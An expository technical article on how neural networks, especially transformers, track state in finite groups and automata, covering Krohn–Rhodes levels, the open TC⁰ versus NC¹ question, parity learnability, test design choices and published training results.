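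Barrington's theorem concerns the hardest sequences, while most tests use random ones, but for groups this makes little difference. To find the product of a hard sequence g_1, …, g_T, we can draw random group elements h_0, …, h_T and replace each g_t with h_{t−1}⁻¹g_th_t. The new sequence is uniformly random, and its product is h_0⁻¹(g_1⋯g_T)h_T, so the original product is easy to recover. A solver that is right on 90% of random sequences can therefore be used to find the product of any sequence with 90% probability. Running it many times in parallel with fresh random elements and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, and a TC⁰ circuit can do the voting.

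### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem and four levels of state tracking

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes extended this division into stages from groups to all finite semiautomata. Their theorem uses cascades, which are chains of semiautomata where each one reads the input and the current states of those before it. The method for S_3 is a cascade of a counter modulo 2 followed by a counter modulo 3 that adds or subtracts depending on the first counter's state. Algebraists call the corresponding operation on monoids the wreath product.

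The theorem also needs a notion of one monoid simulating another. A monoid M divides a monoid N if M is a quotient of N or of a smaller monoid inside N. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* states the theorem as follows. Every finite monoid M divides a cascade of finitely many components, each of which is either a flip-flop, like the memory cell, or a finite simple group that divides M. A simple group is a non-trivial group whose only quotients are itself and the trivial group. The commutative ones are the counters modulo a prime, and the smallest non-commutative one is A_5. Because each group in the cascade divides M, the decomposition adds no non-commutative simple group that M did not already contain. The memory cell with a light switch, for example, needs one flip-flop and one counter modulo 2.

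The hierarchy sorts state-tracking tasks by the components they need and relates each level to a kind of assignment in a program.

| Level | Line of code | Components | Circuit class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once (r-trivial) | `let x = 4` | Switches that can turn on but never off | AC⁰ |
| Overwriting (aperiodic) | `x = 4` | Flip-flops | AC⁰ |
| Self-referential update (solvable) | `x = (x + 5) % 12` | Flip-flops and counters modulo primes | TC⁰ |
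| Swapping (general) | `x, y = y, x` | Any of these, and non-commutative simple groups | NC¹ |

Each level in the table includes the levels above it. Non-trivial groups do not belong to the write-once or overwriting levels, because they are not aperiodic.

The lines of code are a less precise guide than the algebra. Swaps among three or four variables generate S_3 or S_4, which are solvable, so a swapping task needs at least five variables to go beyond counting. Without the remainder in `x = (x + 5) % 12`, x could take infinitely many values and the theorem would not apply. The solvable level includes both parity, which takes a single count, and S_4, which takes three dependent rounds of counting, so choosing between solvable groups requires a finer comparison.

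### What each group can reveal

| Group | Chance | Known method of fixed depth | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_2 | 1/2 | One count modulo 2 | Whether every input affects the answer | Whether the network can use the order of the inputs |
| C_n | 1/n | One count modulo n | Whether the network can count through more than two states | Whether it can use order |
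| S_3 | 1/6 | Two rounds of counting | Whether it can use order | Whether it can go beyond counting |
| S_4 | 1/24 | Three rounds of counting | Whether it can handle more rounds that depend on each other | Whether it can go beyond counting |
| A_5 | 1/60 | None | Whether it can go beyond counting | Which simpler skills a failing network has |
| S_5 | 1/120 | None, except for the parity of the result | Whether it can go beyond counting | Whether a score slightly above chance reflects more than parity |

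Parity is a sensible first test because the task is so simple that a failure is hard to justify. For C_n, a prime modulus such as 5 or 7 is the cleanest choice. C_6, by contrast, splits into separate counts modulo 2 and modulo 3, and a network may learn one without the other. C_6 is still useful for comparison with S_3 because both have six elements. If a network learns C_6 but fails on S_3, the number of states can't be the cause.

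Unlike S_4, A_5 is not solvable, but it also has 60 elements rather than 24, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of solvability. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal avoided this problem by comparing A_5 with two solvable groups of 60 elements, the commutative C_60 and the non-commutative A_4 × C_5.

S_5 is easier to put into words than A_5, since a story about swapping five objects is enough, while a single swap is an odd permutation and so doesn't belong to A_5. But a shallow circuit can find the parity of an S_5 product and guess among the 60 permutations that share it, which doubles its chance of success from 1/120 to 1/60. A_5 offers no such advantage, because all its permutations are even. *Ceiling of a Task* calls a task "maximally serial" if shallow circuits can do at most negligibly better than guessing on long inputs, and cites a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola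 to place A_5 in this category.

What a test measures depends on the group its inputs generate, which can be smaller than the group the test is named after. The swap (12) and the cycle (12345) generate all 120 elements of S_5. If (25)(34) replaces the swap, the inputs generate only ten elements, the rotations and reflections of a pentagon. This smaller group is solvable, and two rounds of counting are enough to solve the task even though it still involves five objects.

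Success on short sequences from A_5 or S_5 also proves little about fixed-depth methods, because a network with enough layers can solve every sequence up to some length. Pairwise multiplication, for example, combines 64 elements in six rounds. The theory concerns sequences that grow while the number of layers stays fixed.

### Whether TC⁰ differs from NC¹

The claim that no model of fixed depth can solve S_5 assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved. By Barrington's theorem, the two classes are equal exactly when TC⁰ circuits can solve the word problem of S_5. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the classes differ when they rule out fixed-depth transformers of polynomial width for non-solvable semiautomata. The hierarchy paper, from November 2026, makes the same assumption when it identifies the finite-state problems in TC⁰ with the solvable ones. The result on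 A_5 in *Ceiling of a Task*, from September, must also depend on it, at least for networks whose precision grows with log n, because a shallow circuit could solve A_5 exactly if the classes were equal. A failure on S_5 can be measured without this assumption, but it can't be explained as an unavoidable result of the architecture.

Known lower bounds for threshold circuits are far too weak to separate TC⁰ from NC¹. TC⁰ allows any polynomial number of gates, so a proof would have to show that tracking state in S_5 needs more than polynomially many gates at every fixed depth. Hatami, Hoza and colleagues (2022) describe the best bounds for explicit functions at depth d > 2 as n^{1+γ} wires, where γ shrinks exponentially as d grows. Even at depth 2, the best lower bound on the number of gates stayed below n² for a decade, until Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) raised it above n² in *Super-quadratic Lower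 Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*.

The gap is narrower than it looks from these numbers. Circuits of depth d provably need about n^{1+c^{−d}} wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. In 2019, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that if a bound of the same form held for an NC¹-complete problem such as S_5 for every c greater than 1, TC⁰ would be separate from NC¹.

No proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal or different had appeared by early December 2026, although AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory that autumn. *Applicative theories can count* (2026), from November, still lists their separation as an open problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results that OpenAI released in October, has 40 entries under theoretical computer science, and none is about TC⁰ and NC¹. The closest result in the index is a proof, in the section on quantum computing, that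 parity lies outside QAC⁰, the quantum counterpart of AC⁰.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result does not imply the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits and gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

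Specialists disagree about how soon such techniques will come. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects many more lower bounds and thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach to proving it. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹, so their disagreement is only indirect evidence about S_5. Wide agreement among experts is not a safe substitute for a proof either. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, was 2, but in November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

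## Setting up the test: inputs, labels and lengths

Two tests on the same group can give opposite results. *Ceiling of a Task* trained small transformers on parity in three ways. When the final answer was the only label, they reached 66% accuracy at length 8 and 50% at every greater length. When every position was labelled with the running parity, 15 of 18 training runs solved the task. Transformers that wrote out the running parities before answering answered correctly at every length from 8 to 256.

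### Inputs: the whole group or a few generators

The simplest choice is to draw every input uniformly from the whole group, which makes every running product uniform too. But the network then has to learn the group's full multiplication table, which has 36 products for S_3 and 14,400 for S_5. A network may therefore fail on S_5 because it hasn't fully learned the table rather than because the sequences are long.

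The inputs can instead be a small set of generators. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, use only the four swaps of neighbouring objects in S_5, which cuts the table to 480 entries. This tests whether a network can repeat a few simple updates many times, as when following a story about swapped objects. But short sequences reach only some of the 120 orders, and a network can infer part of the answer from a sequence's length, as the S_3 example at the end of this section shows.

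Random test sequences are almost always new as a whole, but every pair of neighbouring inputs in them has usually occurred in training. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) withholds some neighbouring pairs of generators from training so that they are new at test time. It uses the group S_3 × S_3, which has 36 states and is equivalent to two separate games with three cups each.

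### Labels: at the end, at every step, or written out

Suppose the task is addition modulo 5 and the input is 2, 1, 0, 3, 4. The running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.

| Format | What the network must produce |
|---|---|
| Final label | 0, after the last input |
| Label at every step | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, each at the position of its input |
| Written chain | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, one after another, once the input has ended |

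When only the final state is labelled, the network has to learn the update rule from final answers alone, so it may fail because training didn't find a solution, even if the network could compute one. Labelling the state at every step makes training much easier and still requires the network to track the state internally. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) defines the task with every running product as a target.

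In a written chain, the text holds the state, so the network only has to find the next input and multiply once at each step. Success therefore shows that it can apply the rule reliably, not that it can track the state internally. The chain also has to be complete. When *Ceiling of a Task* trained four-layer transformers to write only every second product or fewer, accuracy stayed at chance. Four layers are enough to multiply three elements, so the failure probably came from training rather than a lack of depth.

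Some experiments score each step of a chain after giving the network the correct earlier steps, a procedure called teacher forcing. A network that gets 99% of steps right looks nearly perfect under this procedure. But if it has to build on its own steps and never recovers from an error, it gets only 82% of 20-step chains right.

### Lengths and training runs

Experimenters test on longer sequences than they train on to check whether a network has learned a general rule. In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) train on sequences of up to 128 inputs and test on sequences of up to 1,024. Fujii and Yamakita raise the training length on S_5 from 8 to 64 over the first 60% of training and test on lengths up to 2,048.

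The range of training lengths can greatly change the result. In the coin-flip stories of Amos and colleagues, the written-chain model scored 12% on longer stories when trained on up to 10 flips, 38% when trained on up to 20, and 64% when trained on up to 40. It scored 100% on the training lengths each time.

Results can vary between training runs because each run starts from different random weights. Fujii and Yamakita also built a shell game in which a network tracks moving cups and picks the one with the ball. One architecture averaged 73.6% over three runs, but this average doesn't represent any single run, since two runs were perfect and the third always picked the middle cup.

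Delétang and colleagues reported the score of the best run, which depends on how many runs there are. If one run in five succeeds, three runs will include a success about half the time, and 15 runs will include one 96% of the time. So it is hard to compare papers that report the best of different numbers of runs.

### Why final labels make parity hard to learn

If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the parity of a set S of bits is their product, χ_S. As shown earlier, a guess g that ignores at least one bit in S is right no more often than chance, so the average of g·χ_S over uniformly random inputs is exactly zero. A model therefore can't improve its accuracy during training by learning to use only some of the bits in S.

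This lack of correlation also weakens the gradient, the set of derivatives that training follows to reduce the error. Let h be the derivative of the network's output with respect to one weight. With squared error, the labels enter the gradient for that weight only through the average of h·χ_S. There are 2^d possible parities of d bits, all uncorrelated with one another, and the squares of these averages over all 2^d parities add up to the average of h². If the average of h² is 1, the typical size of the average for one parity is 2^(−d/2), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 64 bits. A batch of B examples estimates an average with an error of about 1/√B, so detecting an average this small would take about 2^64 examples.

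Statistical-query theory extends this argument to every method that learns only from approximate averages over the data. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proves a version for neural networks whose gradients are not extremely large. For nearly every choice of S, the loss is still almost as high as guessing would give after any polynomial number of steps with slightly inaccurate gradients.

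The examples contain enough information to determine S. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds S from a number of examples proportional to d. Gaussian elimination combines examples with one another, whereas an ordinary gradient adds up a separate contribution from each.

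Parity is easier to learn when only a few bits matter. An input of d bits has 2^d possible subsets, but only roughly d^k of them contain k bits. When k is small, this is a far smaller number, and the signal is correspondingly stronger. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) showed that ordinary gradient training learns these sparse parities in close to the best time known to be possible. In many cases the first gradient is enough to identify the bits that matter, if it is measured accurately enough.

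*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) extends the hardness result beyond parity. It constructs a large family of almost uncorrelated permutation semiautomata by treating a random input sequence as a random walk on the symmetric group. The result applies when the transition rule is unknown and the alphabet and sequence length grow with the number of states, so it does not cover a test on S_3 alone.

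These theorems assume that the learner doesn't know S, but in the standard state-tracking test S is always the whole sequence, so a statistical-query learner has nothing to find out. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that whether gradient descent learns this full parity depends on the initial weights. It learns efficiently when each weight starts randomly at +1 or −1, but adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents it from learning. Final labels therefore make full parity hard for many ordinary networks, but not all.

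### How intermediate labels help

If the previous state is available, the next state is the parity of two bits, the previous state and the new input. Among 64 bits there are only 2,016 pairs, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 subsets, so gradient descent can find the right pair. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges the steps as a tree instead of running them from left to right. Eight relevant bits are combined into four pairwise results, then two, then one, which splits the problem into seven two-bit parities.

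Labels at every step help even when the network cannot read its earlier answers. The first label depends on one bit and the second on two, so the network can learn the easy positions first and build on them. The hardness theorem in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* applies to a recurrent network that provably learns the task when given intermediate labels, so the difficulty comes from the missing labels rather than the network.

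*Ceiling of a Task* found the same contrast on S_5, where the product is odd exactly when an odd number of the inputs are odd permutations. A transformer trained to predict only whether the product was even or odd, with one label at the end of each sequence, stayed at 48–50% accuracy at lengths 16 to 64. When every running product was given as a label, 19 of 24 runs at lengths 32 to 128 learned this parity.

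### How much data each format needs

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* measured how much training data each format requires, using more than 200,000 training runs. The main task was addition modulo m, for nine values of m from 2 to 100 and maximum lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30. A second set of experiments used S_5. The study compared a six-layer transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a linear recurrent network with a full input-dependent matrix.

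For each combination, the study searched for the smallest training set that was enough to learn the task. It trained up to 15 networks on each candidate set, with three learning rates and five random seeds, and counted the set as large enough if any network's loss on new sequences fell below 0.0001. Training sets could have at most 16 million sequences. The results below are for sequences of 2 to 20 inputs, with all lengths equally likely.

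| Network and labels | Modulus 2 (parity) | Modulus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, final label | not learned | not learned |
| Transformer, written chain | 744 | 1,700 |
| Transformer, label at every step | 2,000 | 2 million |
| LSTM, final label | 64 | not learned |
| LSTM, written chain | 13,400 | 68,100 |
| LSTM, label at every step | 2 | 80 |

A transformer works best when it writes a chain of sums after the input, because it can attend to each sum it has written instead of redoing the whole calculation in one pass. An LSTM updates its state as it reads, so labels beside the inputs suit it better. To write a chain afterwards, it would have to store the entire input and go through it again, which tests memory more than state tracking. Comparing the two architectures in a single format would therefore favour one of them.

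The threshold for counting a task as "learned" is strict. The LSTM with final labels missed it at modulus 5, but with the largest training set it scored 0.84 on sequences twice as long, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample sizes also don't show how reliable training is, because one success in 15 was enough.

The study also varied the mix of lengths. With a written chain at modulus 5, the transformer needed 34 sequences when all had length 30, but 1,700 when lengths ranged from 2 to 30. One likely reason is that the next input is always the same distance back in the text only when the length is fixed.

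A third arrangement added sequences in order of length, using all the sequences of one length before moving to the next. At modulus 5 with a maximum length of 10, the transformer with a written chain needed 2.4 million sequences. There are 2,441,400 sequences of lengths 2 to 9, so it learned to handle length 10 only at about the point where the training set first included that length. By contrast, the LSTM learned parity up to length 20 from the final labels of 13 sequences, none longer than four bits.

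To measure how far lengths help one another, the study defined a sharing factor:

κ = (sum of the sample sizes for separate networks, one per length) / (sample size for one network on all lengths).

A κ above 1 means that data from one length helps with others. On addition modulo 5, with lengths up to 10, the transformer with a written chain had a κ of 0.28, so a single network needed about 3.6 times as much data as all the separate networks together. Transformers stayed near or below 1 in every format. The two recurrent networks were far above 1 with final labels or labels at every step, and near 1 with a written chain. The pattern was the same on S_5 and for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia. Networks with a high κ also tended to succeed on sequences longer than those in training.

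### Reward in place of labels

A reward at the end of an episode carries even less information than a final label, because it shows only whether the last state was accepting. Allchin's hidden-automaton study used such a reward. At each step, the agent had a one-half chance of choosing the input, and otherwise the environment chose it at random.

The agent was a GRU, a gated recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Allchin scored the linear classifier that tried to read the state from its internal features as

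recovery = (accuracy − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. A score of 0 means no improvement on that guess, and 1 means a perfect reading. An automaton counted as having a gap if the average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5.

Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 (83%) had a gap, compared with 20 of the 50 other automata (40%). A more flexible classifier confirmed 103 of the 106 gaps, and the pattern held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

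Most agents with a gap had not learned the task, so a gap didn't usually mean that the agent earned its reward by some trick. The median one achieved only 48% of the best possible success rate, and just two of the 106 reached 85%. Allchin chose the automata to fill particular categories, so the percentages do not describe automata in general.

The proposed explanation resembles the argument about parity. If a random bit follows the agent's action, the final parity is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent did, so the reward carries no information about that action. An agent that does not yet react to later inputs therefore gets a learning signal from an action only if it controls every later step, which has probability 1/1,024 with ten steps to go. An agent that does react can avoid this limit, so the argument explains why learning starts slowly but does not imply that it must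 fail.

Intermediate feedback helped here too. When Allchin rewarded each step that improved the chance of success, the classifier for parity was 30 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common state. With an extra training loss for predicting the true state, the margin was 28 points.

### A test on S_3

The following settings give a small test that covers these points.

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
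|---|---|---|
| Inputs | All six elements, independent and uniform | Guessing succeeds 1 time in 6 at every length |
| Labels | Running product at every position; a second version with final labels only | Separates carrying out the rule from discovering it |
| Written steps | None | The network has to hold the state itself |
| Training lengths | Uniform from 1 to 64 | Short sequences give a usable signal |
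| Test lengths | 64, 128, 256 and 512, with 10,000 new sequences each | The standard error is at most half a percentage point |
| Training runs | Ten, each reported separately | An average can hide a split between success and failure |
| Comparison | C_6 with the same settings | Equally many states, but order doesn't matter |

Even ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

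The labels come from the multiplication table. The row is the current state, the column is the input, and the state acts first.

| State | e | (12) | (23) | (13) | (123) | (132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | e | (12) | (23) | (13) | (123) | (132) |
| (12) | (12) | e | (132) | (123) | (13) | (23) |
| (23) | (23) | (123) | e | (132) | (12) | (13) |
| (13) | (13) | (132) | (123) | e | (23) | (12) |
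| (123) | (123) | (23) | (13) | (12) | (132) | e |
| (132) | (132) | (13) | (12) | (23) | e | (123) |

In Chung and colleagues' table, the column acts first, so the entry for row (12) and column (13) is (132), not (123). Checking one such entry will catch a reversed convention.

| Input | (12) | (123) | (23) | e | (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups afterwards | BAC | CBA | CAB | CAB | BAC |
| Label | (12) | (13) | (123) | (123) | (12) |

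Scoring the parity and the rotation in each answer separately shows which part a failing network got wrong. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) splits S_3 into the same two parts.

### How swaps leak the answer through length

If the test used only the swaps (12) and (23), the six states would form a ring: e, (12), (132), (13), (123), (23) and back to e. Each swap would move one place around the ring, in one direction or the other. The number of swaps alone would then rule out half the states.

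| Number of swaps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from length alone | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 34.4% | 33.3% |

The nominal chance level is 16.7%. Fujii and Yamakita allow for the same effect on S_5 by using a baseline of 1/60 instead of 1/120.

Using only swaps as inputs makes the S_3 task easier, so correcting the baseline does not fix the test. In the earlier two-round solution, the first round finds the sign of each rotation. With only swaps, those signs alternate, starting with plus, so the rotation is the number of (23)s in odd positions minus the number in even positions, modulo 3. One round of counting is then enough, and the test no longer measures whether a network can make one count depend on another.

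Drawing inputs from the whole group avoids the problem. If the test has to use swaps, the experimenter can add "do nothing" as an input with probability 1/2 and give each swap probability 1/4. Even and odd states are then equally likely at every length. The probability still takes many steps to spread evenly round the ring, so the best guess from length alone is right 20% of the time at length 8 and 17% at length 16.

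## What the test shows about transformers

A transformer can fail a state-tracking test for three reasons. There may be no setting of its weights that solves the task, a solution may exist that training doesn't find, or training may find a solution that works only at the lengths in the training data. Researchers have encountered all three with parity.

### Can a transformer represent parity?

The earliest results were negative. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention computes parity at every input length. In hard attention, each head copies the vector at the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over positions. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits at values that attract the attention of the first-layer heads, so that each head depends on only a few of the bits left free. Repeating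 this for every layer leaves an output that depends on a bounded number of free bits, however many remain. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the output.

Standard transformers use soft attention, the weighted average described earlier. Hahn proved that in these transformers, changing one input symbol changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the input length n, where the constant depends on the weights. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, but on a long input it barely changes the network's output. As inputs get longer, the network's cross-entropy, the usual training loss, therefore approaches the value for guessing. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since it can be right every time while giving the correct answer a probability of only 0.5001.

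Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that perfect accuracy is possible. They set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity at every length:

1. The first attention layer gives all positions equal weight. Its output is k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the number of positions, including an extra start symbol at position 0.
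2. The feedforward network compares k/n with i/n, which is part of the position encoding, and marks the position i that equals k.
3. The second attention layer has one head that favours odd positions and one that favours even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if the marked position is odd and negative if it is even.

For even n, the size of the difference is 2 tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant. With 99 bits and c = 1, the network assigns the right answer a probability of 0.50004. In tests on strings of up to 1,000 bits, its accuracy was perfect, but its cross-entropy approached one bit, the value for random guessing.

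Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard variance, can in theory amplify this tiny difference enough to make the cross-entropy as low as desired at every length. But implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and with that constant the cross-entropy rises with length again.

### Shortcuts through the sequence

Liu and colleagues' one-layer parity solution also counts the 1s, but its feedforward network grows with the maximum input length because it has to look up whether each possible count is odd. Their general method for building such a lookup uses four hidden units per value, so counts from 0 to 100 take 404 units. Hahn's bound doesn't rule out this solution, because the constant in the bound can grow with the network.

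Composing in pairs works for every group, unlike counting. In this scheme, each position holds a transformation rather than a state. Layer l multiplies the transformation 2^{l−1} places earlier by the one at the current position, so the first three layers reach back one, two and four places. Here is the scheme applied to eight permutations of three cups, composed from left to right.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
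|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (12) | (23) | (13) | (123) | (23) | (132) | (12) | (13) |
| After layer 1 | (12) | (132) | (132) | (23) | (13) | (13) | (13) | (123) |
| After layer 2 | (12) | (132) | (23) | (12) | (23) | (132) | e | (23) |
| After layer 3 | (12) | (132) | (23) | (12) | (132) | (123) | (23) | (132) |

At position 8, layer 1 combines inputs 7 and 8 into (12)(13) = (123). Layer 2 multiplies the product of inputs 5 and 6 by this result, giving (13)(123) = (23). Layer 3 multiplies the product of inputs 1 to 4, which is (12) and already available at position 4, by the result of layer 2. This gives (12)(23) = (132), the product of all eight inputs. Position 2 needs only one layer, and position 4 needs two.

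A transformer layer can carry out each of these steps with two attention heads, one attending to the current position and the other to the earlier one. The position encodings are points on a circle, so rotating them by a fixed angle makes the second head attend the required number of places back. The feedforward network then composes the two transformations. For a semiautomaton with |Q| states and sequences of length T, the construction uses ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers and vectors with 2|Q| + 2 entries, so seven layers are enough for 100 inputs and ten for 1,000.

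This works for every semiautomaton, including S_5. For solvable ones, Liu and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. Their construction turns the rounds of counting described earlier into layers and adds memory cells for inputs that merge states. The depth grows at most as |Q|² log |Q|. For unsolvable semiautomata, no fixed depth works at polynomial width unless TC⁰ equals NC¹.

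### What training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs with a label at every position. For each semiautomaton, transformers of at least one depth were over 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length. The table gives the best and the median accuracy of 20 runs, averaged over all 100 positions.

| Task | 2 layers | 7 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
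|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on nine squares with walls | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Parity | 99.8 / 83.0 | 100 / 84.8 | 100 / 86.4 | 100 / 99.3 |
| S_3 | 27.2 / 26.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.2 | 100 / 99.3 |
| S_4 | 17.6 / 15.1 | 50.8 / 36.6 | 98.7 / 88.1 | 99.9 / 97.8 |
| A_5 | 23.1 / 18.7 | 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| S_5 | 11.8 / 11.0 | 32.8 / 29.4 | 97.2 / 91.3 | 99.9 / 99.1 |

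The walk was the easiest task here and the only one in which an input can take different states to the same state. A two-layer transformer can solve it by using attention to locate the last time the walker was at a wall and discarding everything before that.

The results don't follow the division between solvable and non-solvable groups. S_4 is solvable, yet it needed more layers than A_5. One reason is that the tasks differed in their input sets and in how informative their labels were. Another is that sequences of 100 inputs are too short to test the theorem, since seven layers can handle them by composing in pairs. The result for S_5 at seven layers is therefore probably a training failure. The pairwise construction uses a slightly deeper feedforward network than these models have, so the comparison isn't exact, but models of the same depth reached 100% on A_5, and S_5 only adds a parity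 to A_5.

Results on parity itself varied between runs. At most depths the best run was almost perfect, while the median run got about one position in six wrong. Chiang and Cholak trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads as their hand-built one, using a single label per string, and it didn't learn parity under any of the many settings they tried.

They then varied only the weight that scales k/n in the hand-built network. Its correct value is 1. If it is 0.1% too high and the string has 500 ones, the computed count is 500.5, so the mark falls equally on positions 500 and 501 and the two heads cancel. If it is 0.2% too high, the mark falls on position 501 and the answer is wrong. As the weight moves away from 1, the loss oscillates rapidly, so gradient descent has no slope to follow back to the solution.

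### Why parity solutions are fragile

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proves that every transformer that computes parity on long inputs must amplify very small differences. Attention averages over positions, so flipping one bit of an n-bit input moves the average by only about 1/n, yet the flip must reverse the network's answer. The network can amplify this difference with large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries and therefore magnifies vectors whose entries are nearly equal.

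Hahn and Rofin define the blowup on an input x by taking the largest magnification in each layer, adding 1, and multiplying the results. For a transformer with H attention heads per layer that computes a function f, they prove that

C · E[blowup(x)²] ≥ as_n(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where as_n(f) is the average sensitivity of f on inputs of length n, and C depends on the size of the weights. For parity, as_n(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows roughly like √(n / log n). It is about 5 at n = 100 and 33 at n = 10,000. The weights or the magnification must therefore grow with length. For majority, whose average sensitivity is about 0.8√n, the right-hand side doesn't grow, so the bound requires no such increase.

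Strong magnification is fragile. It depends on the entries of a vector being almost equal, and a small random change to the weights makes them less equal. The standard deviation rises, the magnification drops, and the function becomes less sensitive. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness,

sharpness = E[(T_{θ+Δ}(x) − T_θ(x))²],

where T_θ(x) is the output with weights θ, and the average runs over random inputs x and random changes Δ of a fixed size. For an exact parity network with outputs of +1 and −1, the sharpness on long inputs is at least 1, minus a term that becomes tiny in wide networks. A value of 1 is what results from replacing every answer with 0. This holds for changes of any size, however small, provided that the inputs are long enough.

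Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points in the space of weights. A random starting point is unlikely to be near one, and gradient descent tends to settle in flatter regions. This problem is separate from the lack of training signal in final labels, which also affects other architectures.

Hahn and Rofin trained each transformer on inputs of one fixed length, between 4 and 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. They then measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and rose little with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the average loss fell to zero just as sharpness jumped.

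The experiments left out runs that didn't converge, so they show what the solutions are like, but not how often training finds one. The theorem covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, with a single output and inputs of growing length. Liu and colleagues trained decoders on sequences of 100 inputs, with a label at every position, so the decoders' success on parity doesn't contradict the theorem.

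### Longer sequences

The same fragility affects length generalization. In Chiang and Cholak's network, a 0.1% error in the scaling weight shifts a count of 20 by 0.02, which is harmless, but it shifts a count of 500 by 0.5, which is enough to make odd and even counts indistinguishable. Training on short strings does little to correct such an error.

Liu and colleagues showed that a network trained on parity can fail even on sequences of the same length as those in training. They trained transformers and an LSTM on 40-bit sequences in which each bit had a one-half probability of being 1, then tested them with probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95. The transformers' average accuracy over 25 runs fell sharply as the probability moved away from one half, while the LSTM's stayed at 100%. We should expect this result if the transformer counts the 1s and looks up the remainder. At a probability of 0.9,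 a typical sequence has 36 ones, but only about one training sequence in 11 million has 36 or more, so training provides almost no examples of such counts.

To check this explanation, they sorted test sequences by their number of 1s. Accuracy was highest for counts near the training average and fell on both sides, more for low counts than for high ones. This is probably because low counts occur in training mostly near the start of a sequence, so the network may have tied them to early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts.

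In tests on lengths up to 128, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond the training length of 40, while the LSTM's remained perfect. Randomly shifting the position numbers by up to 400 places during training helped by making the test positions familiar. Removing position encodings altogether also helped, but neither change made the transformers reliable, so unfamiliar positions are only part of the problem.

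More recent work lets the number of sequential steps grow with the input. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looped the middle eight layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with 24 layers. They trained iteration k to predict the state after the first k moves. After each iteration, the model rescales its internal vectors to the size they had after the first, which prevents drift over hundreds of repetitions. The table gives the accuracy on S_5 after training on at most 16 moves. The model has to identify the item in one of five boxes, so guessing scores 20%.

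| Model | 32 moves | 64 moves | 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, 24 layers | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Single pass, 48 layers | 39% | 14% | not tested |
| Loop trained with random numbers of iterations | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| Written chain of thought | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| PAR | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

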